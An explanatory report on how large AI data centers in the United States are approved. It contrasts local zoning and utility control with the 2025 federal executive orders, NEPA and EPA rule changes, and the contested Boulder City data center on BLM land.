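# Federal fast-tracking of data center permits and the durability of local control in the United States

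## What a large data center needs approved, and by whom

A data center is one or more buildings full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems want very large ones, and since January 2025 the US federal government has tried to speed their construction. Over the same period, a growing number of counties and cities have refused, paused or banned data centers. The federal and local actions mostly affect different decisions. A data center needs approvals from local governments, utilities and state agencies, and usually very few from the federal government.

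The largest projects are campuses, meaning one or more server buildings on a single site. Developers size them by the electric power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), and the big AI campuses run from hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts. In the Monroe County Planning Commission's *Data Center Planning Guide* (2026), a handbook for towns in northeastern Pennsylvania, data centers in the top size class start at 100 MW and cover 100 to 1,000 acres. One Pennsylvania proposal, Project Bolt, could put 18 buildings on 700 acres and cost $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

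### Power, land and time

Servers and their cooling run day and night, and cooling can take about 40 percent of a site's electricity. The Congressional Research Service thinks reliable electricity may be the main physical constraint on where data centers are built and how fast. According to a Department of Energy study it cites, data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. A developer can buy power from the local utility, contract with a distant power plant that delivers over the utility's lines, or generate power on site. Data centers usually take less time to build than power plants, so many developers choose whichever supply will be available first.

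A data center campus needs hundreds of acres, preferably flat and close to a high-voltage line. Farmland often fits, but its zoning usually does not allow a data center. In the summer of 2025, the planning commission of Lyon County, Nevada, voted unanimously to rezone more than 500 acres of farmland for a campus. UC Davis researchers note that the vote alarmed residents who worried about water.

### A 300 MW project

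A hypothetical project illustrates the approvals. A developer wants to build a 300 MW campus of six buildings, each drawing 50 MW, on 400 acres of private farmland in a rural county. At full load, the campus would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. The developer has a two-year option to buy the land. A high-voltage line runs along one edge of the site, and the local utility expects that connecting the campus through a new substation will take five years. The campus would have 120 diesel backup generators of 2.5 MW each. The county's water and sewer authority would supply 200,000 gallons of water a day. An access road would fill 0.3 acres of wetland. The project would use no federal land or money.

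The land is zoned for agriculture. The county's industrial district allows data centers only with a special use permit, so the developer needs both a rezoning and a permit. Five elected supervisors vote on both, under zoning deadlines like Virginia's.

The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center," and the same is true of this project. Many of the reviews run at the same time. Most have no length set by statute, so several of the periods below are approximate.

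| Approval | Who decides | Room to refuse | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Elected county board, on the planning commission's advice | Wide; a political vote | Up to 12 months in a Virginia county |
| Special use permit | Elected board or appointed zoning board | Varies by state; often tied to evidence and written standards | Usually alongside the rezoning |
| Site plan and building permits | Mostly county staff | Little, if the plans meet the rules | Months, often building by building |
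| Water and sewer service | Local utility or authority | Depends on spare capacity | Months; years if pipes or plants must grow |
| Grid connection | Electric utility; state regulators review some contracts | Little outright refusal, but a long queue | Five years here; up to seven in parts of Virginia |
| Air permit for generators | State or local air agency | Little, if emissions stay within limits | Months; a year or more for a major source |
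| Construction stormwater | State agency | Very little; the developer files a notice | Weeks |
| Wetland fill | US Army Corps of Engineers | Little for a small fill | About 45 days |

### The zoning vote

Zoning divides a locality into districts and lists the uses each one allows. Lovelady's *Types of Development Decisions*, a guide to North Carolina law, sorts local decisions by how much judgment they leave to decision-makers. A use is "by right" if existing zoning allows it without a discretionary vote. Staff check the plans against objective standards, and the owner gets the permit if the plans comply. Neighbors normally have no hearing on the permit because the locality held one when it adopted the ordinance. The owner still has to meet building codes and setbacks. Albemarle County, Virginia, also reminds residents in its *Data Center Regulations* that a by-right data center cannot go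 just anywhere.

A special use permit, which some states call a special exception or conditional use permit, involves more judgment. In North Carolina the board works much like a court, hearing sworn testimony on questions such as whether the project is in harmony with the area and whether it would harm neighboring property values. If the developer proves its case and opponents offer only general fears, the board must approve the permit.

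Rezoning is a legislative decision, so elected officials vote for what they think is best for the community. They may consider public opinion, unlike a board that hears sworn evidence. Their decision must still be reasonable and based on land-use grounds, but judges defer to it, and Lovelady considers it difficult to challenge in substance. The rules vary by state. In Florida, according to the City of Jacksonville, a council that rezones a property usually acts in a quasi-judicial role, with less freedom than a legislature has. In Virginia, an elected board may reserve the power to decide special exceptions itself.

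The 300 MW project therefore starts in a weak legal position, because three of the five supervisors can end it. If the land had already been in an industrial district that allowed data centers by right, county staff would have handled approval of the same buildings. Local governments choose between these arrangements, and some have switched. According to the National League of Cities (2025), Fairfax County, Virginia, allows data centers by right in selected industrial and commercial zones, subject to size thresholds and buffers, while the city of Harrisonburg dropped by-right status and now requires a special use permit. In Prince William County, supervisors have begun to remove the by-right rule from a district meant for data centers. Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026) warns that even the substations there might then need special permits. Large campuses already usually need some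 discretionary vote, judging by the law firm DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026).

In Albemarle County, the board of supervisors votes after staff advise the planning commission and the commission advises the board. The two bodies hold separate public hearings, and the commission stage alone is scheduled to take 90 days for an application with a concept plan. Under the Code of Virginia's *Permitted provisions in zoning ordinances*, a county must decide within 12 months unless the applicant agrees to wait. A newer section, *Siting of data centers; site assessment*, requires a site assessment before a locality can approve any new facility expected to need 100 MW or more.

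### Utilities, air and water

A data center with zoning approval still has to secure electricity and water service, and a water authority with no spare capacity can hold up a project that the county board wants. Planners often ask for "will-serve" letters, in which each utility confirms that it can supply the site. The Monroe County Planning Commission advises towns to tie construction phases and occupancy permits to confirmed service.

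The grid connection usually takes longest. An electric utility generally has a duty to serve customers in its territory, so it seldom turns a large one away. It studies how the new load would affect the network, works out which lines and substations it must add, and puts the customer in a queue. In 2024 Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, added one to three years to its usual wait of three to four, Axios (2024) reported. The longer wait applied only to data centers above 100 MW, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024), so it would have applied to a 300 MW campus. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that opposes Dominion's newer method of studying projects in batches, has since complained that the queue could, at worst, take 15 years to cycle through, News From The States reported.

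State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, but the standards come from the federal Clean Air Act, as the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* explains. The requirements depend on a site's *potential* to emit, and EPA assumes by default that an emergency generator runs 500 hours a year. Large emergency diesels may emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 300 MW project's 120 generators would emit about 1,000 tons if they all ran at full power for 500 hours, far above the thresholds of 100 and 250 tons at which the stricter federal programs for major sources generally begin. If the developer accepts an enforceable cap of 45 hours per engine, potential emissions drop to about 95 tons. The site then becomes what Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data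 Centers* calls a "synthetic minor source" and avoids the major-source process.

Most data centers take this lighter route. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service found that state regulators had issued major-source operating permits to only two data center projects. Residents can comment on many minor permits too, but according to S&P Global, EPA was finalizing a proposal in August 2026 to drop the federal requirement for notice and hearings. Gas turbines that ran all year as the main power supply could well make the campus a major source. In Utah, some projects must then monitor the air at the site before applying, which can add about a year.

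### Why so few federal permits

The 300 MW project needs a federal agency's consent only to fill its 0.3 acres of wetland. Anyone who fills federally protected wetlands or streams needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, except in Michigan and New Jersey, where the state issues it for many waters. For small fills, the Corps writes general permits in advance for the whole country. One of these, Nationwide Permit 39, covers commercial developments that destroy no more than half an acre. The developer notifies the Corps before starting and can normally go ahead if it hears nothing for 45 days. The 2026 version is the first to name data centers (Sidley, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*, 2026), but they already qualified under the older versions, according to another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A larger fill would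 need an individual permit, which involves a much longer review.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. It applies to a data center only if the project involves federal land, federal money or a federal permit, and most private projects on private land never enter the process, according to Ungovr's *United States*, an unofficial guide to the law. The Corps has already done its NEPA review for the general permit, so the developer's notice does not require another review.

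Power supply requires federal approval only in particular cases. States control the siting of most power plants and transmission lines, but a new nuclear plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, licenses private hydropower dams and approves interstate gas pipelines. The 300 MW project includes no nuclear plant, dam or interstate pipeline. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, which aims to speed federal permits for data centers, would therefore shorten only the wetland notice. The campus would open no sooner, because the utility needs five years.

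### Where local power comes from

Local governments get their powers from their state, including the power to reject a data center campus, and zoning rests on state enabling laws. Under Dillon's Rule, a locality has only the powers that the state grants expressly or by necessary implication, and courts resolve doubts against it. Under home rule, the state's constitution or statutes give localities broad authority over their own affairs, and they can act unless state law forbids it. Many states mix the two. Counties have some power over land use in 41 states, according to the National Association of Counties' *Land Use Preemption in 2025*.

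A state can usually take back the powers it has granted to local governments. Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. It can be express, where the statute plainly limits local power, or implied, where a court finds that state and local law cannot coexist. Congress can also preempt state and local law, within its constitutional powers. NACo counted 511 state bills in 2025 that would have preempted county land-use powers, mostly over matters other than data centers, and about 27 percent of them passed. Home rule does not seem to have protected counties much, since the bills passed 32 percent of the time in home rule states and 22 percent in Dillon's Rule states. By July 2026, West Virginia was the only state that had taken zoning of large data centers away from localities, according to the American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning*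 (2026).

States can also move the decision to another body. Utah's Military Installation Development Authority applies its own land-use rules inside its project areas, in place of the county's. Other states leave zoning to localities but restrict how they use it. Under Michigan's zoning law, a town can regulate data centers but cannot ban them as a land use, according to WKAR's *Michigan towns grappling with data centers get new planning guide* (2026). Pennsylvania courts strike down ordinances that exclude a lawful use from a municipality entirely or permit it only where nobody could realistically build.

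### Refusal, delay and conditions

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which campaigns on data center siting, calls local zoning a community's best and sometimes only chance to influence a project. The strongest form of that influence is the power to refuse, which local officials have only where the law gives them discretion. Without the rezoning, the 300 MW project cannot lawfully go ahead at this site, whatever other permits the developer holds. The board is therefore a veto point, a body that can block the project by refusing an approval it needs. The developer can look for land in another county, but a utility studies a load at a particular point on the grid, so moving may well require a new study and a new place in the queue.

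Where state law allows, a county can delay a project without making a final decision by asking for more studies, postponing hearings or adopting a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications. A 12-month review does not hold up the 300 MW project if the utility keeps working on its five-year connection in the meantime, but the developer could still lose the land. If the board takes its full 12 months and then votes no, Virginia lets the locality refuse to reconsider substantially the same petition for up to another year. By the end of that year, the two-year land option will have expired, and the developer will lose the site unless the farmer agrees to an extension.

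A county can attach conditions to its approval. Setbacks from homes commonly run from 200 to 500 feet, and noise limits are often 65 decibels at the property line and 55 in quieter areas, according to NACo's 2026 primer on data centers. Counties can also restrict generator testing to daylight, require water studies, or negotiate a development agreement under which the company pays for roads. Such conditions can be expensive. If the 400 acres formed a square with homes on every side, a 200-foot setback would leave about 327 acres for buildings, and a 500-foot setback about 231. The six buildings might still fit, with less room for the substation and the generators. A county could make the site unusable by adding enough of these requirements, even if it never voted against the project. In Pennsylvania, a court could treat an ordinance with that effect across the whole municipality as an unlawful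 ban.

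## The federal orders on permits and environmental review

President Biden signed the first executive order on AI data center permits, Executive Order 14141, on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. President Trump revoked it on July 23 with Executive Order 14318. Federal agencies have since changed their rules on environmental review, wetlands and air pollution. Most of those changes would do little for a project on private land like the 300 MW campus, and none replaces the county's vote. But some make it harder for opponents to learn about a project, delay it or challenge it in court.

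### Biden's order and its replacement

Biden's order, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), mainly concerned data centers on federal land. The Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites and lease them to private companies. Agencies would try to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, so that the data centers could run at full capacity two years later. The Defense Department would also study the common environmental effects of AI data centers once, in a "programmatic" review that agencies could reuse at each site.

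In return, companies had to secure enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, and pay for the environmental reviews and any new transmission lines. The departments were to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center, and the White House budget office was to recommend ways to consult residents. A developer on private farmland would have gained little, because the permit deadlines applied only to federal sites.

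Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), has no clean-power or community conditions. It opens federal land to data centers and also affects private land, because it instructs EPA to rewrite rules that slow permits on "Federal and non-Federal lands."

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. Such a project qualifies for faster treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

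- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security; or
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

A data center that meets the definition will normally also pass the load test, whatever it costs. The $500 million test matters more for supporting projects, such as a power line or a chip factory, which may add little load. The 300 MW campus qualifies if more than 100 MW of its load is for AI, but it still needs all the permits it needed before.

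### Federal money and the 50 percent rule

The order requires the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support for qualifying projects. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are commitments to buy what a project produces. The order also limits when federal money brings a private project under NEPA. If federal aid covers less than 50 percent of a project's total cost, agencies must presume that they lack substantial control over how the developer uses it. The aid then does not count as a "major Federal action," and NEPA does not apply to it.

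Suppose the 300 MW campus costs $2 billion and the developer receives a $600 million federal loan. The loan covers 30 percent of the cost, so the agency can presume that no NEPA review is needed. The presumption applies only below 50 percent, so a $1 billion loan would not qualify. The agency would then have to assess its actual control over the project and might still decide that no review was necessary.

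The order does not define "total project costs," so what counts toward them is open to dispute. If the $2 billion covered only land and buildings, and a tenant installed another $6 billion of servers, a $1.5 billion loan would be 75 percent of the first figure but less than 19 percent of the combined $8 billion.

Opponents could also challenge the presumption. The part of NEPA that the order cites depends on how much control an agency has, and an agency that lends only a small share of a project's funding can still have a lot of control, for example if it can reject designs or stop payments. A percentage in an executive order does not bind a court that is interpreting a statute. Even where the presumption holds, it covers only the financing, so if the same campus needs an individual wetland permit, NEPA still applies to that permit.

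The 300 MW project takes no federal money, so it is not subject to such a review. The rule would let its developer accept a subsidy without triggering that review.

### Exclusions from environmental review

The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of a United States Coast Guard Categorical Exclusion* (2026) defines the three levels of review under NEPA. An environmental impact statement is a detailed study of a major federal action with significant effects. An environmental assessment is a shorter document that an agency uses to decide whether the effects are significant enough to require the full statement. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, so the agency prepares neither document but still checks for unusual circumstances. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026), an exclusion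 can shorten the process from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases.

Trump's order gave agencies 10 days to list existing exclusions that might help data centers. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, was to coordinate new ones. A 2023 amendment to NEPA also lets agencies borrow each other's exclusions. The borrowing agency consults the agency that wrote the exclusion, tells the public how it plans to use the exclusion, and can then apply it immediately.

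In July 2026, the Energy Department adopted the Coast Guard's exclusion for new construction, which has four conditions. The building and its use must substantially comply with local planning and zoning standards. The site must be heavily developed, or previously disturbed land in a developed area. The project must not substantially increase the number of vehicles at the facility, and its scale must match that of nearby buildings. The department's examples include battery plants and new facilities beside power plants, but not data centers.

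If the Energy Department funded the 300 MW campus and had to review it under NEPA, this exclusion would probably not help. The county would first have to rezone the farmland. Even then, six large server buildings on 400 acres of open land would be unlikely to meet the conditions on prior development and scale.

Another set of exclusions is more useful for power lines. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of U.S. Department of Agriculture Categorical Exclusions* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, covers lines under 230 kilovolts that are up to 25 miles long. It also covers higher-voltage lines up to 3 miles long, unless they connect major new power plants to the transmission system. The department expects to use these exclusions when it helps pay for grid improvements. A utility could benefit if it took federal money for a short line to a data center, but the utility for the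 300 MW project takes none.

The department also created an exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors in February 2026, and the Army adopted it in September, according to the Department of Energy's *Department of the Army Notice of Adoption of DOE CX B5.26* (2026). The exclusion could matter for reactors that the two departments authorize themselves, but a commercial reactor beside a private data center would still need its usual license.

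Agencies have changed their general NEPA procedures too. The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide regulations, and each agency now writes its own. The Interior Department finalized its version in February 2026. In June, EPA proposed page limits and firmer deadlines meant to cut the average time to complete an impact statement from about four years to two, according to *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026).

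### The Seven County decision

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what a NEPA review must cover. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the federal board that approved the railway for paying too little attention to the extra drilling and refining it might cause. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and, according to the Compute Law Blog's summary, held that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, especially projects outside the agencies' authority. The justices also instructed lower courts to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of a review.

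The Department of Energy's *Revision of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of NEPA as a "purely procedural statute." NEPA requires an agency to study the significant harm a project would do, but not to reject the project because of it. Opponents who win a NEPA lawsuit usually get a better study and delay the project.

*Seven County* would matter for the 300 MW project if the access road filled two acres of wetland instead of 0.3. The developer would then need an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Corps would have to review that permit under NEPA. If the utility also planned a gas plant 40 miles away to serve the campus, opponents might want the Corps to study the plant's air pollution. But the state approves the plant and the Corps has no authority over it, so after *Seven County* the Corps could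 leave that pollution out with much less risk of losing in court. It would still have to examine the wetland fill. The decision does not change state environmental review laws, where they exist.

### Wetlands, endangered species and FAST-41

Trump's order gave the Army 180 days to consider whether data centers needed their own nationwide wetland permit. The Corps instead named them in Nationwide Permit 39, which they could already use for small fills. The environmental group NRDC nevertheless describes the result as a new shortcut in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*. The new wording may settle doubts about whether a data center qualifies, but the half-acre limit has not changed.

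The change to Permit 39's wording has no effect in Maryland or in Virginia, one of the data center industry's most important states. The Corps has suspended the permit in both states and uses state programmatic general permits instead, according to Wetland Studies and Solutions, an environmental consulting firm.

The order also covers consultations under the Endangered Species Act. A federal agency must consult wildlife officials if a project it permits may affect a protected species. Under the order, agencies would hold one programmatic consultation on the common construction activities expected over the next 10 years, which could save them from repeating the work at each site. But that consultation begins only after the Interior and Energy departments identify federal sites. If a protected species lived in the 300 MW project's wetland, the developer could not count on the programmatic consultation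 to cover it.

FAST-41 is a federal program that coordinates permit reviews for large infrastructure projects and publishes their timetables. Under the order, the Permitting Council, which runs the program, can first list a data center as a "transparency project," whose schedule appears on a public website. It can then move an eligible project to "covered" status, which entitles the developer to a full timetable and closer coordination among agencies. Listing a project does not create a presumption that it will be approved, according to an archived 2020 version of the Permitting Dashboard's *All Projects* page.

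The first data center gained covered status on April 2, 2026, more than eight months after the order. The Permitting Council (2026) announced that the project was an expansion of a campus in Henrico County, Virginia, where the developer QTS already had four buildings. QTS wants federal permits for two more, and the Army Corps is leading the review. QTS expects to begin construction by January 2028, 21 months after the listing. The program may make that schedule more reliable, but it would have little to coordinate because the 300 MW project needs only one short wetland notice.

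### EPA's changes to air permits

EPA's proposals affect more private data centers than the NEPA changes do, because almost every large campus has backup generators. Two of the main proposals concern when construction can start and what the public can see.

The Clean Air Act's New Source Review program requires a permit before a developer builds a major source of pollution. In September 2025, EPA issued guidance that lets developers put up the "core and shell" of a building while they wait for the permit. The core and shell includes the building's foundations, structural steel and outside walls, but not the equipment that emits pollution or that equipment's foundations and pipes, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. The law firm thinks this could save months.

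In May 2026, EPA (2026) proposed a rule that would allow early work on non-emitting parts, including certain cement pads, wiring and piping. Health and environmental groups asked the agency to withdraw it, objecting in Earthjustice's *Health and Green Groups Tell EPA* that companies could complete major construction before they had the required permits. The rule was still a proposal in mid-October.

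As planned, the 300 MW project would not benefit from that rule, because its developer has capped generator use to stay out of the major-source program. A campus that ran gas turbines all year would have more to gain, because its developer could put up the server buildings while waiting for an air permit, which might take a year or more. State officials could still refuse the permit, but they would be deciding after the developer had already spent money building part of the campus.

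The second proposal concerns minor sources, which include most data centers with backup generators. At present, states must publish a notice, make the application and their analysis available, and accept comments for 30 days. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) would let state and local agencies decide whether to take any of these steps. EPA argues that the Clean Air Act requires public participation for major sources but not for minor ones, and that participation is not generally necessary for meeting air quality standards. The agency had received more than 4,200 comments by the August deadline and had not finalized the rule as of October 6, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026).

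A "minor" source can still be large. The Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) counts 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia and reports that Amazon's minor-source permits there allow a total of 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, though backup generators usually run far less than their permits allow. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that the developer VoltaGrid has a permit in Texas for 49.97 tons a year, in an area where major-source rules start at 50. Environmental groups have threatened to sue over that project and another in Texas, alleging that companies divided or limited projects to avoid the stricter process.

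The proposal's effect would vary by state. Ohio now takes comments for 30 days on all its New Source Review permits, and its environmental agency supports the change because it wants the option to adjust the process, S&P Global reported. In Texas, Air Alliance Houston fears that state regulators would eliminate public participation, according to the Texas Tribune. A state whose own rules already require public notice would have to change those rules before residents lost that notice.

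EPA also clarified in May 2026 that some emergency engines may run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies to help stabilize the grid. The 300 MW project's cap of 45 hours per engine would prevent it from using the full allowance. If all 120 generators ran at full power for 50 hours, they would emit about 106 tons at the rate used earlier, exceeding the 100-ton threshold.

Changes to the rules for on-site power could matter more to a developer facing a five-year wait for the grid. In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance that power plants with no connection to the public grid fall outside the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. John Walke of NRDC told Harder that the agency is also considering treating some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment. Those turbines might then avoid the permits that apply to stationary sources. Companies could use them to start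 operating before the utility connected them to the grid, though a county could still refuse the site or, where state law allowed, restrict the turbines.

### The 300 MW project after the changes

The table applies these measures to the original project, with 0.3 acres of wetland fill, capped diesel generators and no federal money.

| Approval | Federal change | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
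| Rezoning and special use permit | None | The county board can still refuse |
| Site plan and building permits | None | None |
| Water and sewer service | None | None |
| Grid connection | The order does not change the queue; FERC is acting separately | Still five years under the order |
| Air permit for generators | EPA may let states drop notice and comment | Same pollution limits; perhaps 30 days less and no public notice |
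| Construction stormwater | The order allows EPA to revise Clean Water Act rules | Little to save on a notice that takes weeks |
| Wetland fill | Permit 39 now names data centers | Clearer eligibility; still about 45 days |

The grid connection still determines when the data center opens, so saving a month on the air permit would not make it open sooner. The order could save much more time on a project that fills a large area of wetland, uses a federal loan or sits on federal land.

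### Why the order cannot override zoning

Trump's order does not mention zoning, and adding a sentence about it would not have displaced county zoning rules. Congress can preempt local law, but a president's order can do so only if the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, even during the Korean War, because he had no such authority.

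Trump's order relies on laws such as NEPA, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. These laws govern how federal agencies review projects and limit pollution, but they do not authorize an agency to approve a private data center in place of a county. Congress has given the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that kind of power over interstate gas pipelines. A company with the commission's approval can build a pipeline through a county that objects, and can take private land for it if it pays compensation. Data centers have no equivalent federal license, and Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws does not create one.

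The federal government also cannot order the five supervisors to vote yes. The Supreme Court has held that even Congress may not command state or local officials to carry out a federal program. The federal government can offer money or speed up its own decisions, but a developer with a federal loan, a wetland permit and a FAST-41 listing still needs the county to rezone the farmland.

### What opponents lose

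Opponents of a data center often use federal reviews to gain time and information. If the 300 MW campus filled two acres of wetland, a two-year federal review would outlast the developer's option to buy the land. The farmer could refuse to extend the option, and the project might fail before the county made a final decision. If the Corps finished its review in six months, opponents would lose that delay and have to rely on the county board.

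A shorter review also gives opponents less to sue over. They can challenge an agency's decision to use a categorical exclusion, but they have no long impact statement to search for errors, and *Seven County* makes it harder to win by pointing to effects the agency left out. The FAST-41 statute gives opponents of a covered project two years to challenge a federal permit in court, instead of the usual six. But a FAST-41 listing also puts the project's federal schedule on a public website, where residents can see which agency is reviewing it and when.

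The loss of air permit notices could matter most where zoning allows data centers by right. The 300 MW project's neighbors will have a public hearing on the rezoning even if the state stops announcing minor air permits. If the same campus were allowed by right, the air permit notice might be the first they heard of its 120 diesel generators, and without it, they might hear nothing until construction began. The county could bring back a hearing for future projects by requiring a special use permit, as Harrisonburg has done.

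## Data centers on federal land

The 300 MW project needs a county vote because it would stand on private farmland. If the developer moved it to federal land, a federal agency would decide how to use the site, and the county probably could not use zoning to block the project. Using federal land is the only way the federal government can avoid county zoning without new legislation, and Executive Order 14318 directs agencies to offer sites. Few projects have gotten far. By early December 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that manages about 245 million acres of public land, had approved one data center, which an appeals board had put on hold.

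### Three ways onto federal land

BLM often grants companies a right-of-way, which lets them build something such as a pipeline or a solar farm on a particular piece of public land for a set number of years. The government still owns the land and charges rent.

The Department of Energy can lease parts of its laboratories and former nuclear weapons sites. Some of these sites once used enormous amounts of electricity, including Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky, where plants enriched uranium.

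The Army, Navy and Air Force can lease out base land that they do not need for now but want to keep. The tenant must normally pay fair market value but can do so in kind, for example by constructing new buildings for the base.

### The Boulder City approval

In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) granted a right-of-way to Townsite Solar 2, a subsidiary of a Texas hedge fund, for a 19 MW solar farm within the city limits of Boulder City, Nevada. The company did not build it. In November 2025 it asked BLM to amend the grant to allow a data center on the same land, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026). BLM agreed on June 26, 2026. Its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* gives the site as 88.5 acres and cites Trump's order.

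BLM issued a "Determination of NEPA Adequacy" for the data center instead of studying its environmental effects. An agency can use this checklist when an earlier study already covers a new proposal. BLM reasoned that the data center was "essentially like" the solar farm because both were industrial, had the same parent company, and would use the same roads. Heatmap News and several people it interviewed found this reasoning baffling. The solar farm would have generated up to 19 MW, while the data center would consume 167 MW, more than three times Boulder City's peak demand. Building the data center would take more than 560 acre-feet of water, compared with an estimated 25 for the solar farm.

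The company was also trying to lease land from Boulder City, which voted against the project on city land. Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, calls the federal application an attempt to bypass the community. The company seems to have pursued both sites at once, because its executives were seeking residents' support at town halls while BLM considered the amendment, according to Boulder City Review's *Loophole lets data center evade public’s scrutiny*. The city had expected about $2.3 million a year from a lease and taxes. The last rent the company disclosed paying BLM for the federal plot was $1,207.67 in 2023, although that was for a solar farm it had not built.

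The city, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges within the Interior Department. On September 1, the board halted construction until it could decide the appeals. Patrick Donnelly, who works for the center, had not expected a halt and called the board "a graveyard for administrative procedures." Judge David Gunter found the two projects "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment," as quoted in Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*.

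Gunter also objected to BLM's description of the construction period. The solar farm would take 12 months to build and the data center 18, but BLM said both would take "12 to 18 months," which hid a 50 percent increase, according to the law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026). The developer argued that a stay might force it to abandon the project, but Gunter gave more weight to the city's potential loss of revenue. Beatty Wozniak notes that the board also considered the national priority on AI infrastructure but held the project to the same NEPA standard as pipelines and power lines.

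Weeks after the stay, Groetzinger reports, BLM asked a judge to set aside the approval so it could reconsider the application. The project was still in dispute on December 2, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review that BLM could add to its environmental study, take comments and "go forward regardless of local opposition." He is probably right about NEPA, but the delay could be costly. Beatty Wozniak advises developers and lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal, and warns that overriding local zoning does not protect them in litigation.

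### Whether a right-of-way can cover a data center

Another objection, which a better study would not answer, is that BLM used the wrong kind of permission. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 lists the purposes for which BLM may grant a right-of-way. Groetzinger, writing for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, points out that the list includes pipelines, power generation and transmission, communications and roads, but not data centers. BLM would probably have to rely on a catch-all category for "other systems or facilities which are in the public interest." She argues that a data center mainly benefits private industry, and that BLM normally authorizes commercial uses through leases under section 302 of the act instead.

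BLM could argue that a data center is part of a communications system, or that AI computing serves the public interest. But the catch-all also requires that a facility need a right-of-way over public land, which is easier to show for a pipeline that must cross the land than for a building that could stand elsewhere. Trump's order tells agencies to offer sites subject to applicable laws, as Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026) notes, so the order cannot add a use to the statute.

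Groetzinger's reading of the statute seems strong, but no court has ruled on it, and the September stay was based on NEPA. If a court agreed with her, BLM could still offer section 302 leases, but it would have to publish a notice and, in most cases, take competing bids. A developer that found a site could then lose it to another company, and residents would learn of the project before BLM approved it.

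### Other proposals on public land

By September 2026, companies had proposed at least 12 data center projects on 17,600 acres of BLM land in six western states. In late October, Groetzinger counted at least 16 applications besides Boulder City. One of the largest projects is a 3,700-acre campus outside Twin Falls, Idaho, which BLM was reportedly considering approving. Developers have also held preliminary talks about a data center in the desert of nearby Jerome and Lincoln counties, where plans for the Lava Ridge wind farm stalled (Pace, 2026, *Data center eyed for Jerome, Lincoln desert where Lava Ridge stalled*).

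The company Rhea Data has applied to build 4 million square feet of data center space and a gas power plant southeast of Boise, according to Dawson (2026) in *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise*. McCandless reports in *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use* that local officials and environmental groups oppose the project and that BLM is still at an early stage of planning.

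Some proposals will not go ahead. In April 2026 Clearway Energy Group asked to replace its application for a Nevada solar farm with one for a data center and gas plant, but it withdrew the request in July. The group that published Groetzinger's article thinks the outcry over Boulder City was probably the reason.

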